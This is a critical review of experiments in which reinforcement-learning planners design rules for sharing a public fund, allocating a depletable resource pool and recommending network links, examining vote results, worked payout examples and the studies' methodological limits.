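Democratic AI used clones only to help train the planner. Koster and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people would vote for the mechanism that the planner had learned. The first measured how people behave under three hand-designed mechanisms. In the other three, players chose between the learned mechanism and an alternative, which was either one of the hand-designed mechanisms, a mechanism trained without human contribution data, or a human referee.

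### The game and its referees

In each group, one player received 10 coins a round and the other three all received the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. A random draw chose the rich player, and endowments stayed the same throughout. The other rules were those of the public goods game described earlier, with contributions multiplied by 1.6, but a mechanism decided how to divide the fund.

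A session lasted 34 rounds. The first ten were practice, with equal shares. Players then went through the two trial games and the vote described earlier, with the mechanisms presented as "referee A" and "referee B", and played four more rounds under a referee chosen by the vote. They knew how the game worked and that they would vote, but nobody explained the referees' mechanisms, so they had to work them out from the payouts.

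The screen first showed what each player would have received under equal shares, and then what they received "after the referee's actions". This display was not neutral, because a referee that shared equally seemed to do nothing, while one that paid people by the number of coins they gave could seem to take money from the poor and give it to the rich player. As a check, Koster and colleagues gave some groups extra practice under another mechanism. They say the learned mechanism remained the more popular in every setting they checked, but they did not publish these results. Extra practice also would not remove any effect of the display itself.

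### Three ideas of a fair share

The *strict egalitarian* mechanism divides the fund equally. The *libertarian* mechanism returns 1.6 coins for every coin a player contributed. The *liberal egalitarian* mechanism pays players according to the fraction of their endowment they contributed, on the principle that they are responsible for their choices but not for what they started with.

Suppose the rich player gives 5 of her 10 coins, two of the poor players each give both of their 2 coins, and the third gives nothing. The fund grows from 9 coins to 14.4.

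| | Rich player | Poor player 1 | Poor player 2 | Poor player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Contribution | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fraction contributed | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict egalitarian payout | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Libertarian payout | 8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Liberal egalitarian payout | 2.88 | 5.76 | 5.76 | 0 |

For the liberal egalitarian payouts, the fractions add up to 2.5, so the rich player gets 0.5/2.5, or a fifth of the fund.

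Each mechanism has an obvious drawback once the final totals include the coins players kept. Under equal shares, the free rider ends the round with 5.6 coins, while the two poor players who gave everything end with 3.6 each. Under the libertarian mechanism, the rich player ends with 13 coins and nobody else has more than 3.2. Under the liberal egalitarian mechanism, the rich player ends with 7.88 coins but could have had 10 by contributing nothing.

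Whether the liberal egalitarian mechanism gives the rich player a reason to contribute depends on how poor the others are. If all four players contribute everything, they receive equal shares of the fund. With *e* coins for each poor player, the rich player's share is

$$\frac{1.6\,(10+3e)}{4}=4+1.2e$$

This is more than the 10 coins she started with only if *e* is above 5. A selfish rich player would therefore contribute when the others have 6 coins or more, and keep her money when they have 2 or 4.

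The 756 players in Experiment 1 behaved much like this. When the others had 2 or 4 coins, poor players under the liberal egalitarian mechanism soon learned to contribute more, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat. Rich players gave more when the others were better off. Contributions fell over the ten rounds under equal shares and rose under the libertarian mechanism. The equal-shares data came from the practice rounds, so inexperience could explain part of the difference, but Koster and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in Experiment 2, where they varied the order of the two referees.

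To win votes, a planner therefore has to please three poor players without discouraging contributions from the rich one, who can put the most into the fund.

### Choosing the strongest rival

The three mechanisms belong to a larger family with two adjustable numbers, *v* and *w*, which Koster and colleagues call the "ideological manifold":

$$y_i = v\,y_i^{\text{rel}}+(1-v)\,y_i^{\text{abs}}$$

$$y_i^{\text{abs}}=1.6\,\big[w\,c_i+(1-w)\,\bar c_{-i}\big],\qquad y_i^{\text{rel}}=1.6\,\frac{C}{P}\,\big[w\,\rho_i+(1-w)\,\bar\rho_{-i}\big]$$

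Here $y_i$ is player *i*'s payout, $c_i$ is her contribution in coins and $\rho_i$ is the fraction of her endowment she gave. The barred terms are the averages for the other three players, and C and P are the sums of the coins and the fractions across the whole group. The number *w* sets how much her payout depends on her own giving, and *v* sets whether giving counts in coins or in fractions.

With *w* = 1, the mechanism is libertarian at *v* = 0 and liberal egalitarian at *v* = 1. With *w* = 1/4, all four players' contributions count equally towards everyone's payout, so the mechanism shares the fund equally whatever *v* is. Other values give mixtures of these rules. At *w* = 1 and *v* = 1/2, the rich player in the worked round would get 5.44 coins and the two generous poor players 4.48 each.

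Koster and colleagues' preprint reports that the liberal egalitarian mechanism beat eight others from this family in the simulated elections described earlier. It won about 65% of the votes when the rival's payouts depended only on other people's giving, 53.3% against the libertarian mechanism, and only 50.6% against the half-and-half mixture.

However, it was the strongest rival only within this family. None of these mechanisms can, for example, withhold payment from players who give less than a set fraction of their endowment, and the planner learned a very similar rule.

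### How people voted

In Experiment 2, 2,508 people each played under the learned mechanism and one of the three hand-designed ones. The learned mechanism won all three contests:

| Coins for each poor player | Votes against strict egalitarian | Votes against libertarian | Votes against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
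| 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 (equal) | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| All groups | 66.2% | 60.8% | 54.5% |

All three overall results are statistically significant, by a test that allows for the fact that four players who shared a game are likely to vote alike. The article combines the two most unequal settings and reports 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian mechanism, which is not reliably different from a tie. The preprint's separate figures show that the learned mechanism did worse in the more unequal of the two. (The vote totals differ slightly between versions, and the article's own chart puts the lowest result at 46.0% instead of 43.5%.)

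In the bottom row of settings, everyone has 10 coins, so paying by fraction and paying by coins give the same result, and the libertarian and liberal egalitarian mechanisms are identical. Koster and colleagues therefore made the same comparison twice with different people, which is the closest the study comes to a replication. The learned mechanism won both times, with about 60% and 65% of the votes.

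The learned mechanism's overall win over the liberal egalitarian mechanism, the best hand-designed one, depends heavily on groups that had no inequality to correct. Among the unequal groups, the learned mechanism received 711 of 1,372 votes, or 51.8%, a lead small enough to be due to chance. It did clearly better when the poor players had 6 coins.

Koster and colleagues also plot the votes of rich and poor players separately. Adding up the four unequal settings gives these shares for the learned mechanism:

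| Rival | Poor players | Rich players |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 72% | 44% |
| Libertarian | 77% | 22% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 50% | 56% |

The learned mechanism beat the libertarian one because poor players outvoted rich ones. When the poor players had 4 coins, only 4 of 36 rich players voted for the learned mechanism. This is a mild form of the majority problem described earlier, since the losing minority had started with more money.

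The pattern reversed in the most unequal groups when players compared the learned mechanism with the liberal egalitarian one. The learned mechanism was preferred by 61% of rich players but only 41% of poor players. It had been trained to win votes in a group that was three-quarters poor, yet the poor majority preferred the liberal egalitarian mechanism. According to the preprint, simulations had already found that mechanism to be optimal here. A player with 2 coins can give only 0, 1 or 2, so a planner has little behaviour to influence.

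These preferences may not hold outside the game. The online players earned up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes. Koster and colleagues recorded no personal information about them, so the data can't show whether richer or older people, for example, voted differently. The computer also chose at random who was rich. People may be happy to redistribute 10 coins that a computer gave to a stranger but less happy to redistribute a salary. A version in which players earned their endowments would test this.

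How players learn about the mechanisms also matters. A player who voted for referee B had just played both games, each of which depended on what three strangers happened to do. She might have voted differently after reading a description of the two mechanisms. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this, citing research in which people choose differently when they learn about risks from experience than when they read about them.

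### What the planner had learned

The learned mechanism is close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half of their endowment. It pays people mainly by the fraction of their endowment they give, so 2 coins from a poor player can count for as much as 10 from the rich one.

A crude imitation illustrates why this could win votes. It uses the liberal egalitarian formula but pays nothing to players who contribute less than half of their coins. If four players have 10 coins each, three contribute everything and the fourth contributes 4, the fund grows to 54.4 coins. The ordinary formula pays the first three 16 coins each and the fourth 6.4. With the cut-off, the first three get 18.1 each and the fourth gets nothing. Three of the four players are better off, and the fourth has a strong reason to contribute more next time.

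This may explain why the learned mechanism did so well in equal groups, where it differs from its rival mainly in how it treats low contributors. Koster and colleagues conclude that people in social dilemmas prefer mechanisms that penalise free riders. That is plausible, but participants chose between two whole mechanisms, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the cut-off.

The most useful missing comparison is between the learned mechanism and a liberal egalitarian formula with a cut-off at one half. If players liked both equally, the formula could replace the neural network, though the network would still have been useful for finding the cut-off. If players preferred the learned mechanism, its finer details would matter too.

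Koster and colleagues could describe what the network had learned because they deliberately gave it no memory. In each round it receives only the four endowments, the four contributions and the four fractions, and it outputs four shares of the fund. The researchers could feed it every possible set of contributions and plot the results. Their "beach plots" put the rich player's contribution on one axis and the poor players' average contribution on the other, and use colour to show the rich player's share. They could not have drawn these plots if payouts could depend on everything that had happened since the first round.

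These plots simplify the mechanism by averaging over the three poor players. Suppose each poor player has 4 coins, and the rich player gives everything. In one group the poor players give 4, 1 and 1, and in another they give 2 each. Both groups appear at the same point on the plot. The ordinary liberal egalitarian formula gives the rich player 40% of the fund in either group. With a cut-off at one half, she gets 50% in the first group and 40% in the second. The learned mechanism has something like a cut-off, so its payouts can vary in ways that the plot doesn't show.

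Because the mechanism has no memory, it cannot penalize players for earlier rounds, which Koster and colleagues count as a benefit for privacy. It also treats players alike whatever their position in the list. But it can't distinguish a player who fails to contribute once from one who never contributes, and a human referee might reasonably treat those two differently. Training a second planner with memory would show how many votes the mechanism loses without it.

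### Training on selfish players

Experiment 3 tested whether the planner needed human data on how people contribute. Koster and colleagues trained a second planner the same way, but with the rational players described earlier, who adjust their contributions to earn more, in place of the clones. These players still voted by the formula taken from human votes, so the difference between the two planners came from how the simulated players contributed.

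Of 736 new people, 57.2% preferred the mechanism trained on clones. In unequal groups, the other mechanism favoured the poor so heavily that the rich player soon stopped contributing.

It may seem odd that a planner trained on selfish players would expect a selfish person to tolerate this. The way those players learn offers a likely explanation, though Koster and colleagues don't test it. A rational player considers only whether giving slightly more or slightly less would raise her earnings. Take the liberal egalitarian mechanism, with poor players who have 4 coins and contribute all of them:

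| Rich player gives | Rich player ends the round with |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 |
| 9 | 8.75 |
| 10 | 8.80 |

A simulated player giving 9 coins earns slightly more by giving a little more, so it moves up to 10 and stays there, even though it would earn most by giving nothing. A real person can notice that she ends every round with less than she started with, and try keeping all her coins. A planner trained on the simulated player could learn to pay the rich very little without the fund shrinking during training.

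The human votes were less one-sided than this account suggests. The clone-trained mechanism won clearly when the poor players had 6 or 8 coins, with 66.7% and 64.5% of the vote. It got only 55.4% and 51.4% when they had 2 or 4 coins, where the incentive to neglect the rich player, and the damage from doing so, ought to be greatest. Across the unequal groups, 71% of rich players preferred the clone-trained mechanism, as did 56% of poor players, whom the other mechanism was supposed to please.

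In equal groups the two mechanisms were about equally popular. The clone-trained one won 47.9% of the vote, so training on thousands of recorded games gave it no advantage there. Koster and colleagues conclude that human data "may be crucial", which is fair if limited to this comparison, where human data did better than one simple model of selfish behaviour. Simulated players who compare every possible contribution, or who learn by RL as the AI Economist's workers do, might have trained the planner not to neglect the rich player.

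### Human referees

In Experiment 4, people replaced the planner. Koster and colleagues recruited 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Each referee followed a tutorial, took a quiz and played three practice games with clones, seeing how many votes they had received after each one. After a short refresher, the referee divided the fund by hand in every round of the real game, for a group in which the poor players had 4 coins each.

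The learned mechanism won 62.4% of the votes according to the article's text, though the accompanying chart shows 138 of 219 votes (63.0%). Its main supporters were again the poor players, who gave it 69% of their votes, compared with 45% among rich players.

Human referees seldom gave the rich player a very low payout, and they gave too little to poor players who had contributed a large share of their small endowments. Their payouts generally depended less on contributions, so a poor player who gave all 4 of her coins might have received little more than one who gave 1.

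The researchers delayed the learned mechanism's payouts to match the time human referees took to decide, so speed does not explain the result. The payouts took an average of 40 seconds, slightly longer than the referees' 33.

The votes from Experiment 2 suggest that the referees were not a strong baseline, although Koster and colleagues consider them one because people have a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair sharing. In groups with the same endowments, the liberal egalitarian formula received 48.2% of the votes against the learned mechanism, whereas the referees received about 38%. Different people voted in the two experiments, but the gap suggests that an average referee would have won more votes by applying this one-line formula than by following her own ideas.

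The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people improvise under time pressure than of the limits of human design. The planner was trained on about ten million simulated games, and its mechanism competed against 61 attempts by beginners. A better test would give a few people the data from the earlier experiments and a week to write down a mechanism, and let them try it on clones before putting it to a vote.

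### Later experiments and objections

HCMD-zero partially replicates this result, because its planner learned a similar mechanism without being trained against the liberal egalitarian one. Balaguer and colleagues describe the learned mechanism as setting a threshold below which a contribution counts as free riding. The similarity makes it less likely that the original cut-off was only a way to beat one particular rival. But most of the same researchers ran both studies, with similar clones and a similar network, so independent confirmation would be stronger evidence.

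*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) reports a later game about a shared resource in which players preferred a simpler mechanism, even though the trained one had produced a large surplus.

Independent evidence about the cut-off comes from an experiment without any neural network. Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026), in *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, let groups of five vote in every round on how to share a fund that doubled their contributions. Members could vote to pay those who had given at least the group's average, to pay those who had given no more than the average, to share equally, or they could abstain. The 76 groups played 25 rounds each, under one of four conditions:

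| Condition | Average contribution out of 10 | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no voting | 3.88 | – |
| Voting is free | 6.99 | 2.4% |
| Voting costs 1 unit | 6.44 | 26.7% |
| Voting costs 3 units | 5.12 | 40.0% |

When voting was free, most people voted to reward those who had given at least the average, and contributions rose over time instead of falling. This is consistent with the idea that people will support a mechanism that withholds money from low contributors. However, everyone had the same endowment, so the experiment can't show whether people also want to compensate those who start with less. It is also unclear how much a trained planner adds, because these groups nearly doubled their contributions by choosing from three simple options.

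Voting costs matter for any planner that learns from votes. When a vote cost 3 units, members who abstained had an average return from the fund, after voting costs, 1.84 units higher than active voters in the same round, so they had a reason to leave the voting to others. Players in Democratic AI voted once, at no cost, on a screen that everyone had to complete. If voting took effort, a planner would learn mostly from the people who still voted, whose preferences may differ from everyone else's.

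*Against “Democratizing AI”* objects more broadly to the movement to involve the public in AI. It argues that such efforts duplicate existing institutions, use a lot of resources and create moral blind spots of their own, and that making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic would be better. Koster and colleagues avoid some of this criticism by rejecting "AI government" outright. They present their method as a way to discover mechanisms, and leave the decision to adopt one to elected representatives.

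The objection about resources is harder to answer. The first three experiments needed 4,776 people, on top of roughly 4,000 sets of pilot data, to find a popular way of dividing one fund among four players. Players also had no say in the endowments, the growth of the fund or the rival mechanisms. The researchers chose the rivals, which Koster and colleagues regard as a safeguard because it keeps people in control of the process. But a mechanism may win every vote because the researchers left out more popular alternatives.

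## Keeping a shared pool and a network of partners going

In Democratic AI, players received new endowments every round, so a group that contributed nothing in one round could recover in the next. But in fisheries and forests, people who take too much this year leave less for next year. Koster and colleagues' 2025 study addresses this problem with a planner that distributes resources from a shared pool that can run out permanently.

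### How long a pool can last

The pool starts at 200 units, which is also the most it can hold. Each round, the planner divides some or all of it among four players. Each player keeps part of her allocation as earnings and returns the rest, which grows by 40%:

$$R_{t+1}=\min\Big(200,\;R_t-\sum_i e_{i,t}+1.4\sum_i c_{i,t}\Big)$$

Here R is the size of the pool, $e_i$ is player *i*'s allocation and $c_i$ is what she returns. If the planner hands out everything, a full pool stays full only if the players return at least 1/1.4 of what they receive, or about 71%. Each player gets 50 units from a full pool. If all four keep 14 and return 36, the 144 units returned grow to just over 200, and the group can earn 56 units every round, or 2,240 over 40 rounds. If each player keeps half, the pool shrinks by 30% a round and the group earns only about 330 units before nothing is left. Returning too much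 also reduces the group's earnings, because any growth beyond 200 is lost.

The hand-designed mechanisms in the study mix two ways of sharing out the pool:

$$e_{i,t}=w\,\frac{R_t}{4}+(1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}$$

With *w* = 1, everyone gets an equal share, and with *w* = 0, each player's share is proportional to what she returned in the previous round. Shares in the first round are always equal.

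Equal allocation gives players little reason to limit what they keep. Suppose everyone has been returning just enough to keep a partly filled pool steady, and Ana keeps one extra unit. The pool is then 1.4 units smaller in every later round. The group earns 0.4 units less per round, so by the third of those rounds it has lost more than the unit Ana gained. But Ana bears only a quarter of the loss, so she gains overall unless the game lasts more than ten further rounds. The other three have the same incentive, and if she expects them to act on it, she has even less reason to return the unit.

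Proportional allocation removes this temptation. While the pool is below its maximum, each player's next allocation is exactly 1.4 times what she returned, as if she had a private account that grew by 40%. But a player who returns nothing receives nothing in the next round, so she can never return or receive anything again. Koster and colleagues call this a poverty trap. Players can also fall into it gradually. If a player starts with 50 units and always keeps 40% of her allocation, it shrinks by 16% a round. After 23 rounds it is below one unit, and she has to keep it because players can return only whole units.

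Even a careful player can lose ground when the pool is full. If Ana returns 36 of her 50 units and the other three return 45 each, the pool would grow to 239 but is capped at 200, and Ana's share is only 42. If three players eventually drop out, the fourth receives the whole pool every round and has good reason to look after it. Koster and colleagues quote an old maxim that "the monopolist is the conservationist's best friend".

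### Four mechanisms and 160 groups

Koster and colleagues trained a planner on behavioural clones to maximise the players' total earnings over 40 rounds. In each round, its network takes in the size of the pool and the previous round's allocations and returns. The planner can leave part of the pool unallocated. Unlike the Democratic AI planner, it has a memory, so its allocations can depend on earlier rounds. A version without memory did slightly worse.

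In Experiment 1, 640 people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups for each of four mechanisms. Players did not know how many rounds there would be, and their pay depended on what they earned up to a randomly chosen round. This discouraged them from planning on taking more for themselves at the end.

| Mechanism | Gini coefficient of earnings | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active |
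|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (*w* = 1) | about 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed (*w* = 0.5) | about 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional (*w* = 0) | just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| Learned | just over 0.2 | 65% | 36% or 55% |

Groups under equal allocation earned the least. Their Gini coefficient was low mostly because the pool collapsed before anyone could earn much. Proportional allocation produced the highest earnings of the three hand-designed mechanisms, but at least one player always lost out.

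The learned mechanism produced a significantly larger surplus (here, the total that players kept) than proportional allocation (p = 0.001) and divided it more equally. Koster and colleagues describe the surplus as "~150% greater". Literally, this means two and a half times as large, but people sometimes use such phrases to mean one and a half times as large. The article shows the averages only in a graph, so the exact size of the gain is unclear.

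The last column of the table has two figures for the learned mechanism because the article's wording doesn't quite fit its numbers. The article reports that 65% of the games lasted to the end with at least one player, and that 55% "of these" still had all four, which would be about 36% of all games. But 65% of 40 games is 26, and no whole number of games is 55% of 26 (14 would be 54% and 15 would be 58%). The 55% may instead refer to all 40 games, since that gives exactly 22. All four players also stayed to the end in 12 of the 40 mixed games, which used a simple half-and-half rule. If the figure for the learned mechanism is 14, it hardly improved on that rule, whereas 22 would be a clear improvement. The average number of active players did not differ significantly between the two.

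The learned mechanism earned much more than proportional allocation even though about as many games survived under both, probably because lone survivors were too cautious. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, a preprint, reports that in simulations with clones, a player who had the pool to herself typically returned more than it needed, and much of the growth was therefore lost at the 200-unit limit. With all four players active, returns under the learned mechanism were close to the ideal 71%.

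Koster and colleagues left out the roughly 10% of games in which a player dropped out. This could affect the comparison between mechanisms if people were more likely to leave after a mechanism cut them off and left them with nothing to do. Proportional allocation cut people off for the longest, so leaving out these games may have made it look more inclusive than it was. The article doesn't break down the dropouts by mechanism.

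### Short exclusions and generous readmission

The learned mechanism often gives a player nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then readmits the player with a generous allocation. It also shares more equally when the pool is fuller. To confirm that the pool's size caused this, the researchers gave the network false pool sizes in simulated games. The allocations were about as unequal as under the proportional rule when the figure was a tenth of the true size, and became more equal when it was too high.

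An example with made-up returns shows why this pattern works. Suppose the pool holds 150 units, three players return 80% of what they get, and Ben returns nothing. If all four receive equal shares, the pool falls to 126. If the planner leaves Ben out, the other three get 50 each and return 40, and the pool grows to 168. After two more rounds like this, it is full.

At that point, excluding Ben gains the group nothing, since the other three would return enough to push the pool past its limit. If the planner readmits him with 50 units and he returns only 20, the pool falls by just 4 units, although Ben keeps 30. The group therefore loses little by giving someone another chance when the pool is full. A large allocation also gives that person enough to make a useful return, while readmitting them with two or three units would achieve little.

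Koster and colleagues compare this with successful strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that punish defection but forgive it quickly. Proportional allocation resembles a harsher strategy that never cooperates again after a single defection.

They also suggest that generous allocations encourage players to return more. Their evidence is that a player's allocation was more closely related to what she returned in the same round, after seeing it, than to what she had returned before. But players can't return more than they receive, so larger allocations would go with larger returns even if generosity didn't change anyone's attitude. A better test would randomly give similar players different allocations and compare the *fraction* they return.

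A drawback of the learned mechanism is that it sometimes cut off players who had just returned a sizeable amount, according to the preprint's analysis of exclusions. Such a player would have had trouble working out why.

The planner learned to do more than get through 40 rounds. When Koster and colleagues let clones play for up to 1,000 rounds, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the learned mechanism, 105 under proportional allocation and 32 under equal allocation. Game length varied widely, though, with a standard deviation of 251 rounds for the learned mechanism.

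### A one-line imitation

Koster and colleagues then tried to write down the main idea as a formula. They kept the mixture of equal and proportional shares, but let the weight on equal shares depend on how full the pool was:

$$w=\Big(\frac{R}{200}\Big)^{22}$$

They call this the interpolating baseline. Because the exponent is so high, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full:

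| Units in the pool | Weight on equal shares | Allocation to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

A player who has dropped out needs at least one whole unit before she can return anything. Under this formula, she gets it once the pool reaches about 169 units, which ends her exclusion. The fuller the pool is beyond that, the more she has to start again with.

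Koster and colleagues chose the exponent by trying 101 values in games with clones and keeping the one that produced the highest earnings. Lower exponents did worse because they readmitted players too early, with allocations too small to be useful. The rule is simple to state, but the researchers needed the neural network to suggest its form and the clones to set its only parameter.

Experiment 2 compared the formula with proportional allocation and the original learned mechanism, again with at least 40 groups for each. Both the formula and the network produced higher earnings than proportional allocation, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The formula also produced a lower Gini coefficient than either alternative. A study of this size could have missed a modest difference in earnings, but the results make it hard to argue that the network's extra complexity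 brought much benefit.

### A better planner that people liked less

The researchers next trained new clones on a larger set of 990 games, which included games under the learned mechanism, and used these clones to train a second planner. Experiment 3 compared this planner with the formula, using 80 groups for each. This time groups earned more under the planner (p < 0.05), but the formula again divided the earnings more equally.

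That difference in equality may be due more to the planner's objective than to the use of a neural network. Koster and colleagues had trained the planner only to maximise total earnings. In further simulations, they added a penalty for inequality, and the resulting planners lowered the Gini coefficient but also reduced earnings somewhat. They did not report testing these planners with people, so it is unclear whether a network trained for both goals would beat the formula.

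Players rated the formula more highly than the network, even though the network had earned its players more. After the game, they rated how much they agreed with eight statements. They judged the formula fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were keener to play with it again.

However, the two groups received very different explanations. Players under the formula read that the manager would give to everyone when the pool was large and favour those who had returned the most when it was small. Players under the network learned only that the manager aimed to help them all earn as much as possible. This difference probably helps explain why players found the formula's policy easier to understand, and a policy that people understand may also seem fairer to them.

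The researchers could have separated the effect of the rule from that of its explanation by giving some players the formula with only the vague message, and others the network with a rough description of how it excludes and readmits people. The ratings are also weaker evidence than the votes in Democratic AI, because each player had experienced only one of the two mechanisms and nothing depended on her answers.

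### Playing again with the same people

Forty rounds may be too few for players to learn how a mechanism works, so the 80 groups in Experiment 4 played three games in a row, half under the second planner and half under proportional allocation. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

The learned mechanism earned more in all three games. Its earnings rose from the first game to the third, while earnings under proportional allocation fell. This matters because a mechanism that depended on confusing people would probably have done worse as they got used to it.

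But the instructions may have put proportional allocation at a disadvantage. Its players read that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each allocation, and that each player could be better off individually by taking more. Taking more earns a player more in a single round but usually less over a whole game, because under this rule a player who returns less also receives less. With a starting allocation of 50 and a pool below its maximum, a player who kept 40% for 27 rounds would earn about 124 units, compared with about 386 for keeping 29%. Some players may have followed the hint and earned less as a result. Koster and colleagues also left the formula out of this experiment, so they could not tell whether the formula's results also improve with practice.

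Koster and colleagues point out that, in an important departure from most real shared resources, players in the game cannot help themselves to the pool. The planner decides how much each of them may use, as in a fishery where an authority issues quotas and can enforce them perfectly. Many real fisheries have trouble because people exceed their quotas, which no allocation rule can fix.

Players also could not talk to one another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that look after forests, pastures and fishing grounds by making and enforcing their own rules, and laboratory studies have found that even non-binding talk can sustain cooperation. Koster and colleagues excluded these options to test what allocation alone could achieve, so their results can't show whether a trained planner would do better than letting the same four players talk.

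### Many overlapping pools

Most people depend on several shared resources, and some depend on many more than others. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates 50 individuals on a network, with an average of four neighbours each. Every individual is the centre of a small pool that includes her neighbours, so a well-connected person belongs to many pools. An individual can cooperate only if she has enough resources to contribute to all her pools, which creates another poverty trap.

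Equal allocation led to almost no cooperation. Proportional allocation kept about half the population cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A trained planner achieved nearly full cooperation and a Gini coefficient of about 0.3 on networks with a few highly connected members.

The planner learned with help from Koster and colleagues' interpolating formula. RL alone failed because bad early allocations caused a collapse from which the planner could learn little. Oin and colleagues therefore had it imitate hand-written "teacher" rules during the first half of training. They counted a run as successful if cooperation ended above 90%. Without a teacher, none of eight runs succeeded, and average cooperation was 5%. With equal and proportional allocation as teachers, average cooperation was 61%, but no run succeeded. When they added the interpolating formula as a teacher, seven of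 eight runs succeeded, and average cooperation was 94%.

They then simplified the learned mechanism into a rule based on how many neighbours a person has. The rule protects people with few connections from falling into poverty, rewards contributions from people with a moderate number, and redistributes more around the best-connected. It behaved much like the learned mechanism and worked better when the simulation was changed.

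This is not yet a policy for people. The simulated individuals copy a random neighbour's choice, more often if that neighbour is earning more. They do not anticipate, resent or remember exclusion. Koster and colleagues used clones fitted to thousands of real decisions and tested the result on people, so their evidence for the formula is much stronger than the evidence for extending it to networks.

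### Recommending who should be linked to whom

A planner can also influence cooperation without handling money, by changing who interacts with whom. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) tested this idea with 1,024 people in 64 networks. Simple bots with hand-written rules intervened in people's choice of partners, and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over the game.

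McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network as a planner that recommends which links between people to make or break. In their game, 16 people are connected in a network and play 15 rounds for real money. Each round, a player either cooperates with all her neighbours, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each of them 10 cents, or defects. The planner receives the whole network and everyone's latest choice before making its recommendations, which players can accept or refuse.

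A player with ten neighbours pays 50 cents to cooperate. If eight of them also cooperate, she receives 80 cents and ends the round 30 cents ahead. If she had defected, she would have ended it 80 cents ahead, so this is a social dilemma like the others.

The researchers trained the planner with simple bots instead of the neural clones Koster and colleagues used. After the first round, a bot cooperates with probability

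$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 n+\beta_2 m+\beta_3 m/n+\theta_i)}}$$

where *n* is its number of neighbours, *m* is the number who are cooperating and $\theta_i$ is its own general tendency to cooperate. Four fixed probabilities determine whether it accepts a recommendation, depending on whether the link is to be made or broken and whether the other player cooperated. McKee and colleagues chose all these numbers to fit the behaviour of people in the comparison groups.

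Those groups played under three simpler planners. One never changed the network. Another picked 30% of all possible links at random each round and recommended reversing them. The third was based on the approach of Shirado and Christakis, and recommended separating defectors from cooperators and then linking cooperators to each other. Across all conditions, 69.5% of players cooperated in the opening round. By the last round, the rates had moved apart:

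| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Clustering cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained network | 13 | 77.7% |

Only the trained planner raised cooperation above its starting level, and its lead over each alternative was highly significant. The clustering rule did much worse here than in the earlier study, where cooperation ended at 79.4%. The experiments had different designs, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to conclude that training always beats a hand-written approach.

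### How the planner treated defectors

Clustering rules isolate defectors, partly to protect everyone else and partly to punish them. The trained planner did something different. These are the shares of opportunities in which it recommended a change:

| Pair of players | Recommended a link if they had none | Recommended breaking an existing link |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 99% | 3% |
| A cooperator and a defector | 58% | 50% |
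| Two defectors | 0% | 100% |

Defectors' neighbours were therefore nearly all cooperators. Defectors ended up at the edge of the network with a few links each, while most cooperators formed a densely connected core. Early in the game, the planner often linked defectors to cooperators, but later it broke more of these links.

McKee and colleagues call this approach conciliatory, which fits the earnings, since defectors on average never earned less than cooperators. A defector with only four neighbours, all cooperating, makes 40 cents a round, while the cooperator in the example above makes 30. The researchers were surprised that cooperation still spread, and suggest that people may have been following a sense of fairness or conforming to those around them.

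The bots' formula does not include earnings, which helps to explain why the planner found this strategy. The planner could not have learned to make defection unprofitable, and could change a bot's choices only through the number and behaviour of its neighbours. The human result is informative because real people had money at stake and still responded in much the same way. A small neighbourhood may also have helped financially, because with four neighbours it costs only 20 cents to start cooperating.

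McKee and colleagues tested their explanation more thoroughly than most researchers in this field do. They wrote an "encouragement" planner that uses only the players' latest choices and the round number. For example, it recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. The planner did about as well as the neural network in 14 new groups.

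The trained planner also produced unusually dense networks, but its choice of links mattered more than their number. Cooperation declined in the 12 groups with a planner that produced a similar number of links but ignored who had cooperated. It fell steeply in the 13 groups with a planner that added as many links as it could.

The researchers could not fit the bots and train the planner until the comparison groups had played, so they did not assign people to all the conditions at the same time. Differences between earlier and later recruits could have contributed to the results, although they would have to be large to explain a gap of more than 16 percentage points. About a quarter of recruits failed a test on the rules and did not play. The shared-pool study and this one both came from Google DeepMind and have three authors in common, so a replication of either by another group would be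 valuable.

A planner for a real network would also need information that is rarely available. In the game, every choice is either cooperation or defection, and the planner sees all of them. On a social media platform, an algorithm would have to guess from clicks and messages who was cooperating, and a wrong guess could push a harmless person to the edge of the network. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that using opaque algorithms to shape people's contacts may have unintended effects, such as polarised opinions.

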